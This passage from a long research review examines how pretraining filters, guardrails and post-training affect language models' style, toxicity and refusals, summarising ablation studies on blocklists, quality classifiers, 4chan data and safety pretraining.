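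Nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages, even among sites on the same topic. The Gopher rules, which DeepMind devised for its Gopher model to check length, repetition, symbols and common words, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. The organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and many belonged to online shops. Personal pages are closer to ordinary prose than product listings are. A quality filter can therefore make a corpus less formal in one respect while favouring newspapers in another.

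The filters also gave conflicting results. One of the 50 topics in *AboutMe* had "blog" and "like" among its most typical words, so it probably contained many personal blogs. Lucy and colleagues simulated using classifiers and language detectors to either remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages or keep only the highest-scoring tenth.

| Filter | Pages with the blog topic | All pages |
|---|---|---|
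| Classifier trained on GPT-3's reference texts | 16% removed | 10% removed |
| Classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites | 21% removed | 10% removed |
| Gopher rules | 19% removed | about 28% removed |
| fastText, a language detector | 22% kept | 10% kept |

The two classifiers removed more of these pages than average, while the Gopher rules kept them and the language detector gave them high scores. A pipeline that combined such filters might leave the share of blogs roughly unchanged. Filters based on the same reference text can also disagree. Lucy and colleagues compared a classifier trained on Wikipedia with a filter that measured how well a statistical model of Wikipedia predicted each page. The two filters' rankings of the 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38.

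Language detectors can also affect style. CLD2, the detector used for the Pile corpus, was 2.4 times more likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia than one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained translations or switched between languages, and others contained English that the detectors failed to recognise. Many bilingual writers routinely mix languages, and a filter designed for one language per page makes such writing rarer in the corpus.

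### Filters in recent corpora

These audits covered filters introduced between about 2019 and 2023, and practice has since changed. Dodge and colleagues recommended against blocklists for web text. Soldaini and colleagues used neither C4's blocklist nor a quality classifier for Dolma's web pages. They combined the Gopher rules with one rule from C4, which removes paragraphs that don't end in punctuation. That rule marked 22.7% of all characters for removal. It helps remove menus and headings, but it may also remove informal writing, because people often leave out the final full stop in casual posts. FineWeb, another large open corpus from 2024, left this rule out. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb's developers used a blocklist of adult websites, a language detector, C4's remaining quality rules and filters from Gopher's corpus.

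A newer kind of quality classifier is trained on a language model's ratings. To build FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, the developers had the tuned model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a smaller model on 450,000 of these ratings and kept pages with a predicted rating of at least 3. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a language model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, reports that this removed about 92% of the text. The developers' own paper, *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), shows that a threshold of 3 gave the best average benchmark results and that the filter raised the share of pages on education and history and lowered the share on business and entertainment.

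This design complicates attribution because Llama's ratings may reflect preferences from its own post-training. The filter would then pass those preferences on to the corpora of other models, so even a base model's style may come partly from another model's post-training.

The educational filter seems to have sharply reduced the share of African American Language. *Data Caricatures* found the dialect in about 0.03% of FineWeb documents and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents. By the selection formula, a document containing it was only about 3% as likely as an average one to survive the filter. The estimate relies on the same imperfect dialect model as before, but even a large error would leave a substantial drop. The study also ran 16 automated filters on web text from another corpus, and 13 of them were more likely to remove African American Language than White mainstream English. The African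 American Language texts were also shorter on average, at 510 words against 785 if the study measured length in words, and some filters penalise short documents whatever their dialect.

Not every corpus has followed FineWeb-Edu. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, used a quality classifier on its web pages but set the threshold extremely low, to remove only noisy text. The list behind C4 is also still in use, as the German model from 2026 shows. For many commercial models, nobody outside the company can tell which filters were used. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found that those on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did not mention a filter for harmful content.

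Stranisci and Hardmeier also compared seven filters on the same samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, using text that mentioned named people. Two quality filters removed 11% to 45% of the mentions, depending on the filter and the group of people. C4's word list removed 1.6% to 4.2%, and three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1%. The comparison understates how much the word list removes in practice, because the study dropped only the sentence containing the match, whereas C4 drops the whole document. Quality filters still probably account for most of the text that such pipelines discard. Whether they also account for most of the change in style depends on the ratios in the selection formula, which the study did not measure for style.

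### Filters and guardrails on the same sentences

After training, a developer can add a guardrail, a separate model that checks what users write or what the assistant answers and blocks whatever it classifies as unsafe. A user who never sees a certain kind of language can't tell whether the corpus lacked it or a guardrail blocked it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares four pretraining filters with three guardrails on the same sentences from Common Crawl. The filters were C4's word list, Hatebase's list of slurs, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, from academic researchers.

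They measured agreement between each pair of systems with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. C4's word list scored about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 with Llama Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more with each other (0.60) than with any filter.

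The overlap with C4's list is an example of the overdetermination described earlier. Where a guardrail would block sexual vocabulary anyway, dropping the list might not change what users see. With a kappa of 0.50, this would be true of some sentences but not others.

In other areas, the filters and guardrails flagged different material. The researchers collected 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, and each guardrail classified between 1.5% and 4.2% of them as unsafe. Llama Guard flagged sentences mostly for intellectual property (35%) and privacy (34%), which none of the filters is designed to detect. Nearly a quarter of Qwen3Guard's flags were for politically sensitive topics. If an assistant avoids such material, these four filters are unlikely to be the cause, though other filters or post-training could be.

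The study's results on social groups are harder to interpret. C4's list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people, and all three guardrails also flagged a larger share of the sentences about transgender people. But the researchers calculated these rates only for sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so C4's rate for a group is higher when the other filters flag few sentences about that group. The gap in ordinary web text could be wider or narrower.

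Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages probably overstate how often people would disagree with the systems in general.

For stylistic defaults, the comparison only partly separates the layers. It shows which layer would flag a given sentence, but a guardrail accepts or rejects an existing answer, while post-training changes how the assistant phrases one. The study also ran the guardrails on isolated sentences that people had put on the web, and it tested no text written by a model.

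### Missing text and a model's style

An audit can show which text a filter removed, but not how the model would have written if that text had stayed. The share of remaining documents with a given feature isn't enough to predict this, because two filters may leave the same share and still produce models with different habits.

Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 documents contain swearing. Half of the 1,000 are news articles and half are forum posts, and all the swearing is in the forum posts. One developer uses a word list that keeps 15% of the documents with swearing and all the documents without it. Another uses a quality classifier that keeps all the news articles and 10% of the forum posts, whether or not they contain swearing.

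| | Word list | Quality classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with swearing | 30 of 830 (3.6%) | 20 of 550 (3.6%) |
| Forum posts with swearing | 30 of 330 (9%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

The two filters reduce swearing equally across the whole corpus, but they can affect a base model differently because it responds to the register of its prompt. When continuing forum posts, a model that reproduced its corpus exactly would swear in 9% of them if trained on the word-list-filtered corpus and in 40% if trained on the classifier-filtered corpus, the same rate as without filtering. With only 50 forum posts to learn from, the model trained on the classifier-filtered corpus might not reproduce them well, and might use the style of the news instead. Finding out which happens would require a training ablation.

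## Pretraining experiments that vary the filtering

In a filter ablation, the researcher changes only the filter and keeps the architecture, number of training tokens, settings and tests the same for every model. A consistent difference between the models is then an effect of the filter, or of something else the filter changed in the corpus.

Researchers have published experiments that vary pretraining filters since at least 2021, usually to make models less harmful or more accurate. The main results are therefore toxicity scores, refusal rates and benchmark accuracy, not counts of swear words, hedges or formal vocabulary. The experiments do show how closely a base model follows its corpus and whether differences between base models survive later training.

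### What else a filter changes

Filtering out a style usually removes topics too. A filter that discards pages with swearing also discards many pages about sex or rap. A model trained on the rest might swear less because it writes more politely about everything, or because it writes less often about the subjects people swear about. Asking every model to write on the same topics partly solves this problem. The researcher can also resample the remaining documents until each topic has the share it had before filtering.

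Filtering also shrinks the corpus, so the filtered model either trains for less time or, as in Tice and colleagues' experiment, trains on some documents more often. A useful control is another model trained on a random sample of the unfiltered corpus that is the same size as the filtered one.

Two models trained on the same data differ a little, because a random seed sets their initial weights and often the order of the documents. With one run per filter, researchers can't distinguish a small effect of the filter from this variation.

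The models in these experiments are also small, ranging from 128 million to 1.7 billion parameters. A small model may learn roughly how common swearing is without learning where people swear. The same filter could have a stronger or weaker effect on a larger model that distinguishes registers better, depending on the prompt.

### Filtering out toxic text

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, tested a filter that looked for hateful views as well as listed words. They wrote short "trigger phrases" that expressed racist or nationalist opinions. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model then calculated log p(t | d), the log-likelihood of each phrase t as a continuation of the opening of document d. If a racist slogan would fit naturally after a page, the page probably expresses similar views. The filter removed documents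 whose highest score was above −4.0, which shrank the dataset by 3.7%.

One experiment compared four models of 355 million parameters. The first was trained on unfiltered text, the second on text that had passed a blocklist, and the third on text that had passed both the blocklist and a likelihood filter. The fourth was the second model, fine-tuned for 30,000 more steps on the text that had passed both filters. Each model generated 5,000 continuations, and the third and fourth models had lower maximum toxicity than the other two. Because the fourth model also had more training than the second, its result combines the effect of the filter with that of the extra steps.

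A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that a blocklist can make a model worse at predicting even sentences that contain no blocklisted words. Ngo and colleagues trained two models of 128 million parameters, one with a blocklist and one without, and measured their perplexity on a standard set of test sentences. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. The unfiltered model's perplexity was 73.12 and the filtered model's was 80.44. When the researchers dropped every test sentence with a blocklisted word, the figures were 85.69 and 94.31. The filtered model's perplexity was 10% higher in both cases.

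In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used 1.4-billion-parameter models and filtered C4 more heavily. They scored each document with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on online comments, and removed documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on its scale from 0 to 1. Each model generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each of 100,000 prompts taken from the web, and also generated text without a prompt. The percentages below show how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

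| Training corpus | Documents kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

Counting a prompt as toxic if at least one of its 25 continuations is toxic makes large changes look smaller. If every continuation had an 8% chance of being toxic, 88% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation. If the chance were 2%, 40% would. A fall from 87% to 41% could therefore mean that toxic continuations became about four times rarer, although real prompts vary too much for an exact conversion.

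Even the model with the strictest filter often wrote something toxic after a toxic prompt, so it had kept some ability to match a prompt's hostile register. The rise from 9% to 11% without a prompt is odd, since a stricter filter should not make toxic text more common. It may be chance variation between runs, and training with several seeds per filter would have shown whether it was.

All the models trained for the same number of steps. The model with the strictest filter therefore trained on each remaining document about four and a half times as often as it would have with the full corpus, if the average document length stayed the same. Welbl and colleagues found no sign of overfitting (learning the particular documents instead of general patterns), but they had no control model trained on a random 22% of C4.

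They did measure how filtering affected the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting each token. The strictest filter raised the loss by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be. The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in White-aligned English (a loss of 5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, but the filtered models were worse at those about women.

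Loss is a poor guide to how often a model will write in a given style, because a small rise in loss could accompany a large change in how often the style appears. Suppose a developer checks a model's finished texts and rejects 99 out of 100 of those in one dialect, while accepting everything else. The dialect could become up to 100 times rarer in the output. Welbl and colleagues show that such a filter raises the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n, where ε is the lowest acceptance rate and n is the length of the text in tokens. With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the limit is 0.046, about a quarter of the 0.17 by which their strictest corpus filter raised the loss on the least toxic documents. The limit is small because the effect of rejecting a whole text is averaged over all its tokens.

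The closest they came to judging style was asking people whether each continuation matched its prompt in topic and style. Results for the other models were within 1% of those for the unfiltered one. Filtering evidently didn't cause mismatches that readers noticed, but readers who see one continuation at a time wouldn't notice if a model swore half as often.

### Why a toxicity score is not a count of swear words

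Perspective API defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. By this definition, a remark that someone is too stupid to vote is toxic even though it contains no profanity, and a friend's "bloody brilliant" is probably not toxic. Measures of toxicity and profanity overlap because profanity is one of the things the classifier learned to detect, but one can change without the other.

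Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 outputs contain swearing, and the classifier flags 30 of them. It also flags 70 outputs that contain insults but no swear words. A corpus filter that halved the number of these insulting outputs would reduce the flagged total from 100 to 65, even if 100 outputs still contained swearing.

The score is also a probability, so a higher score means the classifier is more certain that a text is toxic, not that the text is ruder. A model's average score can fall because its texts have become harder to classify, even if they contain as many swear words as before.

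The classifier's errors matter more as real toxicity gets rarer. Welbl and colleagues had people rate the continuations and found that most of the high-scoring ones from the strongly filtered models were false alarms. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 from the model with the strictest filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Dialect had a similar effect. When prompted with tweets, this model produced at least one high-scoring continuation for 22% of those in African American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters found no clear difference, giving average scores of 0.02 and 0.04 with standard errors of about the same size.

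Welbl and colleagues used the same classifier, Perspective API, for both filtering and testing, which introduces a circularity. If the classifier wrongly scores some informal writing as toxic, filtering removes that writing from the corpus, and the model then gets a better toxicity score for not producing it. This makes a shift toward formal writing look like a reduction in abuse.

Counting swear words directly would avoid these problems but create others. Welbl and colleagues point out that stopping after 20 tokens can cut a longer word down to "ass", which would mislead a word list as easily as a classifier. The toxicity score can't measure hedging even roughly, because a polite answer can use "perhaps" many times or not at all.

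### Quality filters can increase toxicity

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that quality filtering made models less polite, even though it favours edited prose. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and the Pile, including a set with different quality and toxicity filters. They used a version of C4 without the usual blocklist filtering. Their quality classifier, which Google had used for its PaLM model, took Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as examples of good text. At four thresholds it kept 91%, 84%, 73% or 46% of C4, while the toxicity thresholds kept between 98% and 61%.

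Toxicity filtering made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. At the strictest threshold, accuracy on question-answering tests fell by an average of 2.7% relative to the unfiltered model. Longpre and colleagues think the smaller amount of data could explain the drop. Quality filtering also removed data, but it improved most test results and increased toxic output.

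Books may be part of the reason. The Pile's books scored high on quality but contained far more profanity and sexual content than its other sources, probably because novels do. Longpre and colleagues also removed one source at a time from the Pile and retrained the model:

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 6.9% | −5.2% |
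| Social text | 1.2% | +0.4% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% |

A classifier that scores text by its resemblance to both books and Wikipedia may therefore favour two kinds of text with opposite effects. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality documents from C4 also made the model's output more toxic. Longpre and colleagues conclude that one can't predict a filter's effects from a single quality score.

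Formality and swearing may need separate explanations. Gururangan and colleagues found that a similar classifier gave higher scores to articles without "I" and "you", so a quality filter could make a corpus's grammar more formal while making swearing more common.

### Models trained on a single register

The most direct way to test the effect of register is to train a model on one register only. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) did this using a large web corpus whose documents an automatic classifier had labelled by register. They trained a separate model of 1.71 billion parameters on each of twelve categories, including discussion forums, news, opinion, speech and song lyrics. Each model trained on up to 100 billion tokens, but some categories were smaller than that. The speech category had 32 billion tokens, so its model went through them 3.1 times.

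Myntti and colleagues scored the models on nine benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge but did not examine their writing style. The results therefore don't show whether the forum model would answer a neutral prompt in the tone of a forum, or how much more it would swear than the news model. The team planned to use the models in later research, and comparing their styles would require no new pretraining.

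The accuracy results still matter for style, because developers often choose text by its effect on benchmarks. News was among the worst registers, although some quality classifiers favour it, and opinion was among the best. The best mixtures combined instructions, descriptions and opinion. Adding forum discussions or speech to a mixture lowered accuracy. Each addition left less room for the other registers, so forum posts may only have been less useful than the text they replaced. Either way, a developer who selected text by these benchmarks would have a reason to leave out conversation, even without any view about style.

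### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Most of the experiments so far stop at the base model. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, mentioned in the first section, continued past that stage. The researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two seeds at each step.

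They then tried to reduce toxicity with a prompt that asked for respectful language and with steering. Steering involves finding a direction in the model's internal activations that separates toxic from non-toxic text, then pushing the activations away from toxicity while the model writes. They also tested supervised fine-tuning and DPO on general-purpose data. Perspective API scored the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

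| Intervention | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without an intervention, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic on both collections than the model trained only on C4, but it was less toxic after any of the interventions. DPO reduced the ToxiGen score by 6% in the C4 model and by 45% in the 4chan model. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model's advantage was only about two points. With steering, toxicity scores were lowest when around 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and they rose again with larger shares.

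Part of the 4chan model's advantage under steering came with a larger increase in loss on ordinary web text. Strong steering raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, compared with 2.60 to 2.88 for the C4 model. Comparing settings with similar losses is therefore fairer than comparing settings with the same nominal strength. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model still did much better, scoring 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the C4 model scored 19.8 at 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, its advantage nearly disappeared at the stronger settings, where it scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the C4 model scored 13.3 at 2.88.

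The researchers' explanation is that a model represents a concept more distinctly when it has seen more examples. A network with more concepts than internal dimensions has to store some of them in overlapping directions. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as the largest absolute overlap between its direction vᵢ and that of any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

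Each v has length 1, so the value is 0 if a direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve concepts, a rare concept became less entangled as its share of the data grew. If toxicity is entangled with harmless concepts, suppressing it will disturb them too. Simple classifiers could detect toxic text slightly more accurately from the activations of the OLMo model trained with 25% 4chan than from those of the C4 model, which gives some support to this account.

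The experiment approximates the two-by-two design, with the pretraining data as one factor and the later intervention as the other. The DPO results come closest to the comparison needed for an assistant. But the researchers varied the data by adding a single forum, with its own topics and slang, to the already filtered C4, instead of turning the filter off. Restoring the varied pages that C4's blocklist had removed, including novels and medical pages, might have a different effect.

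The number of training tokens wasn't constant either. The researchers kept the clean text fixed, so adding 4chan text raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the models with more 4chan text also trained for longer. On a test of general knowledge, the researchers compared models at equal numbers of tokens and found small differences, but they reported no such comparison for toxicity.

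Welbl and colleagues' results suggest that the reversal depends on the kind of intervention. They also tested an output filter, which drew up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier labelled safe. With toxic prompts, this lowered the share of cases with a toxic continuation from 87% to 31% for the unfiltered model and from 41% to 8% for the model with the strictest corpus filter. Filtering the corpus therefore reduced toxicity both with and without the output filter. An output filter checks finished text, so it doesn't depend on how the model represents toxicity internally, whereas steering does and preference optimisation may. Whether a corpus filter makes an assistant swear less could therefore depend on how the developer discourages swearing afterwards.

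### The last text before post-training

Base models that look alike after supervised fine-tuning can still respond differently to the next training stage. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B after about 49 billion tokens and continued pretraining six copies of it, each on 500 million tokens from a different source. The sources were ordinary web text, differently filtered web text, mathematics, synthetic educational text, prose about norms and the governance of AI, and safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with three seeds.

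After supervised fine-tuning, the models were within about one percentage point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. DPO then made all of them refuse less often. Refusals fell by 32.2 points in the model that ended pretraining on web text and by 24.0 points in the one that ended on safety text. The gap was wider after reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task unrelated to safety (16.9 against 6.1 points).

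The order of the text mattered as well as its content. Lu and colleagues trained two further models on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. On one of the three tests, refusals fell by 34.8 points when the safety text came last and by 50.7 when it came first. The effect also depended on the safety text's share of the pretraining. The safety text reduced the loss of refusals by 9.1 points when it was about 1% of the earlier pretraining, by 3.0 when it was about 0.1% (with a standard deviation of 4.5 between seeds), and by about 0.5 in a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens.

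Refusal is a behavior, but it was measured largely by wording. A program classed an answer as a refusal if one of ten patterns, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", appeared in its first 300 characters. A separate classifier that didn't rely on these phrases agreed in 97% to 99% of cases. The models don't seem to have learned the phrases themselves from the safety text, because the prose about norms contained more explicit refusals yet gave no consistent protection. If hedging or swearing followed the same pattern, a researcher who counted them only after supervised fine-tuning would wrongly conclude that the corpus made no difference.

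Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also found differences that post-training had hidden. They pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different corpora and gave them the same kind of instruction tuning, including examples of refusals. Almost none of the models then complied with harmful requests. But after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, the models complied at quite different rates:

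| Pretraining corpus | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the documents rated safest | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of less safe documents | 33.6% |
| With examples of refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

As with the 4chan experiment, removing the worst text did not produce the best-behaved model. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The improvements came from text they added, much of it written by a tuned Llama model. The refusals, for example, had to keep a "consistently respectful and educational tone". These corpora therefore differed in style as well as safety, and the models trained on them may have become more formal, but the researchers did not measure formality.

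Rewriting pages could help separate style from topic, because it keeps roughly the same content. A researcher could train one model on informal pages and another on formal rewrites of them. The rewriting model's habits would also enter the corpus, so the comparison would need a third model trained on rewrites that keep the informal style.

### The missing experiment

To attribute a stylistic default to a filter, researchers would need to combine parts of these designs and count the stylistic features themselves. Four corpora would be enough to start with, all drawn from one crawl after language detection and the removal of duplicates:

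| Corpus | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Random sample | Shows the rates without a content filter |
| Blocklist filter | Shows the effect of removing documents with listed words |
| Quality filter | Shows the effect of preferring text that resembles edited prose |
| Quality filter with the original mix of topics restored | Separates the effect of style from that of topic |

The researchers would cut all four corpora to the same number of unique tokens and train for the same number of passes over each. Each corpus would need at least three seeds, making at least twelve pretraining runs. Every model would then go through identical supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. The researchers would save a checkpoint before post-training and after each of its two stages, which gives at least 36 models to compare.

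All 36 models would write from the same prompts, worded so that a base model can continue them and a tuned model can answer them. The prompts should cover several registers, including casual chat, and people should respond to them too, as a human baseline. The researchers would count swear words (including respelled and asterisked forms), weakeners, strengtheners and Biber's features. They could also compute a toxicity score to see when it diverges from these counts.

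Measuring rare features takes a lot of text. A million words contain about 10 swear words at the tuned model's rate in the first section's example, and about 20 at twice that rate. The expected chance variation in the difference is about √(10 + 20), or 5.5, so a gap of 10 could easily be due to chance. With ten million words, the counts would be about 100 and 200, and the gap would be nearly six times the chance variation. Swear words tend to cluster in the same outputs, so the experiment would need more text than this calculation suggests. Generating more text from one model also can't replace training another model with a different seed, because it doesn't measure how much pretraining runs vary.

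A university group could afford a small version. The 4chan experiment needed at most 12 hours on 16 H100 processors for each model, or 192 processor-hours, so twelve runs of that size would take about 2,300 processor-hours before post-training. Myntti and colleagues' models took about 11,000 processor-hours each on different hardware, so twelve runs at that scale would take about 132,000. Running the small version at two or three model sizes first would show whether a filter's effect grows or shrinks with scale.

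## Comparing base models with their tuned versions

Pretraining a model twice takes a lot of compute, but when a developer releases both a base model and its tuned version, outsiders can compare them with much less. They give both models the same task, count a feature in each set of outputs and calculate r_tuned / r_base, the last factor in the first section's identity.

Researchers usually infer that tuning caused a feature if it appears only in the tuned model, and that the feature came from human authors, the crawl or the filters if the base model already has it. To attribute a feature to tuning, they have to show that the base model lacks it, which they can't do with a small sample or an unsuitable prompt. To attribute it to human text, they have to know that the base model didn't learn it from text written by other assistants. Even then, tuning might have produced the same feature even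 if the corpus hadn't contained it.

Tuning can also make a feature common without teaching it. *llm style*, an annotated reading list by the statistician Alex Reinhart, describes a study in which Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four tuned models. Nearly 90% of the stories had stock elements such as a character called Elara, a lighthouse or a clockmaker. OLMo is the only one of the four models with open training data, and these elements are rare in that data, even in the part used for fine-tuning. Most stories in the data involve copyrighted characters or adult content. If tuning teaches models to avoid both, they may fall back on the few kinds of story that remain.

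### Continuing the same human texts

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared base and tuned models with people on the same texts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts in six registers: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They gave each model the first passage and asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. The second passage served as the human baseline, so they compared each model's text with human writing in the same register, on the same topic and by the writer the model was asked to imitate.

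The models were Llama 3 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), each as a base and a tuned model, and the tuned models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers dropped a text if any of the six models refused or gave an unusable answer, which left 8,290. They then measured 66 of Biber's features. GPT-4o differed from people most clearly in features typical of dense, noun-heavy prose:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people | Paired effect size (d) |
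|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Smiling, she left" | 5.3 times | 1.38 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he lied is obvious" | 2.6 times | 0.77 |
| Nominalisation | "development" | 2.1 times | 1.23 |
| Phrasal co-ordination | "soil and water" | 1.9 times | 0.81 |

The effect size d is the average difference between paired passages divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences were normally distributed, GPT-4o would have the higher rate in about 92% of pairs at a d of 1.38 and in about 78% at a d of 0.77. These habits show up in most passages, whereas the gap in expressions of obligation came largely from a few heavy users.

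The tuned models, Llama included, used participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate and nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times. GPT-4o used passives with no stated agent, such as "the window was broken", about half as often as people. The base Llama models were closer to the human rates on all of these features, and model size made little difference.

The base models also chose words most like people did, so Reinhart and colleagues attribute the other models' unusual vocabulary to tuning. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. The tuned models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did.

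They also trained simple classifiers to tell each model's text from human text, then tested them on a second collection of about 9,600 texts and their continuations. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Accuracy of a logistic regression |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 90.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 91.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 75.3% |
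| Llama 3 8B, base | 75.3% |

The base models' text was harder to detect but could still be distinguished from human text. A random forest, a classifier that can use combinations of features as well as single ones, typically scored 93% to 98%, though it also did worse on the base models. The base models' text therefore differs from human text partly in how features combine, which comparing one rate at a time would miss.

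Some habits were present before tuning. All four Llama models joined clauses with words like "and" more often than people did, and used fewer downtoners such as "barely" and "nearly". Both GPT-4o models did the opposite. Llama's two habits probably come from pretraining, or from the task of continuing a text, while its noun-heavy style comes from tuning.

A test on GPT-3.5 gives further evidence that tuning shapes style. The random forests trained on the tuned models' text did better than chance on GPT-3.5's academic abstracts, while those trained on the base models' text were right only 50% of the time. Tuned models from two companies evidently share some habits that the base Llama models lack.

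The evidence is strong for Llama 3, where the researchers had both versions. They had no untuned version of GPT-4o, so the conclusion there rests on analogy. The comparison also doesn't show which part of post-training matters. Pressure to be brief may be one factor. *llm style* reports that Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with a penalty on length and found that it came to prefer some of the denser constructions.

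### What text continuation equalises

Continuing a text suits a base model, which was trained to predict the next words, and it gives both versions the same topic, register and sample of style. But the task is less natural for a tuned model, which may treat the text as a request to answer. The tuned Llama models sometimes began by announcing the continuation, so "continuation" was among their most overused words. The base models had a problem with repetition. The smaller one seemed to use "Deborah" 52 times as often as people, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one document.

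Because the prompt asked for a particular style, the experiment doesn't measure stylistic defaults directly. Habits that survive an instruction to imitate someone else are strong, so the experiment probably understates how far tuned models depart from human style when they answer a question with no style instruction. This matters especially for swearing, because a tuned model might swear when it continues a script full of swearing but never in ordinary chat.

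The dropped texts could also bias the result. About 31% of the original 12,000 were dropped, and a text was removed for all six models if even one refused it. If the models refused crude or violent passages more often than others, the remaining sample would contain fewer of the passages on which base and tuned models differ most.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used the same kind of continuation and measured each model's position on Biber's dimensions. Because passages by the same human author also vary, they divided the average difference between model and human text by the standard error of the differences between two consecutive human passages. A three-point shift therefore scores higher on a dimension where an author's consecutive passages hardly differ than on one where they vary widely. Models tended to shift towards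 the informational end of Biber's first dimension, but by very different amounts.

Continuation can also reveal how tuning changes writing that is already formal. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), as summarised in *llm style*, had base and tuned models complete the second half of medical abstracts, and looked for words that became more common with tuning. With few exceptions, these were words of Romance origin, as "commence" is and "begin" is not. The researchers suggest that such words carry formality and prestige because they entered English through the ruling class. Reinhart would like to see the individual words before accepting this explanation. A list would also show whether the shift is towards formal words in general or only towards a few particular ones.

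### Ranking a tuned model's words under its base model

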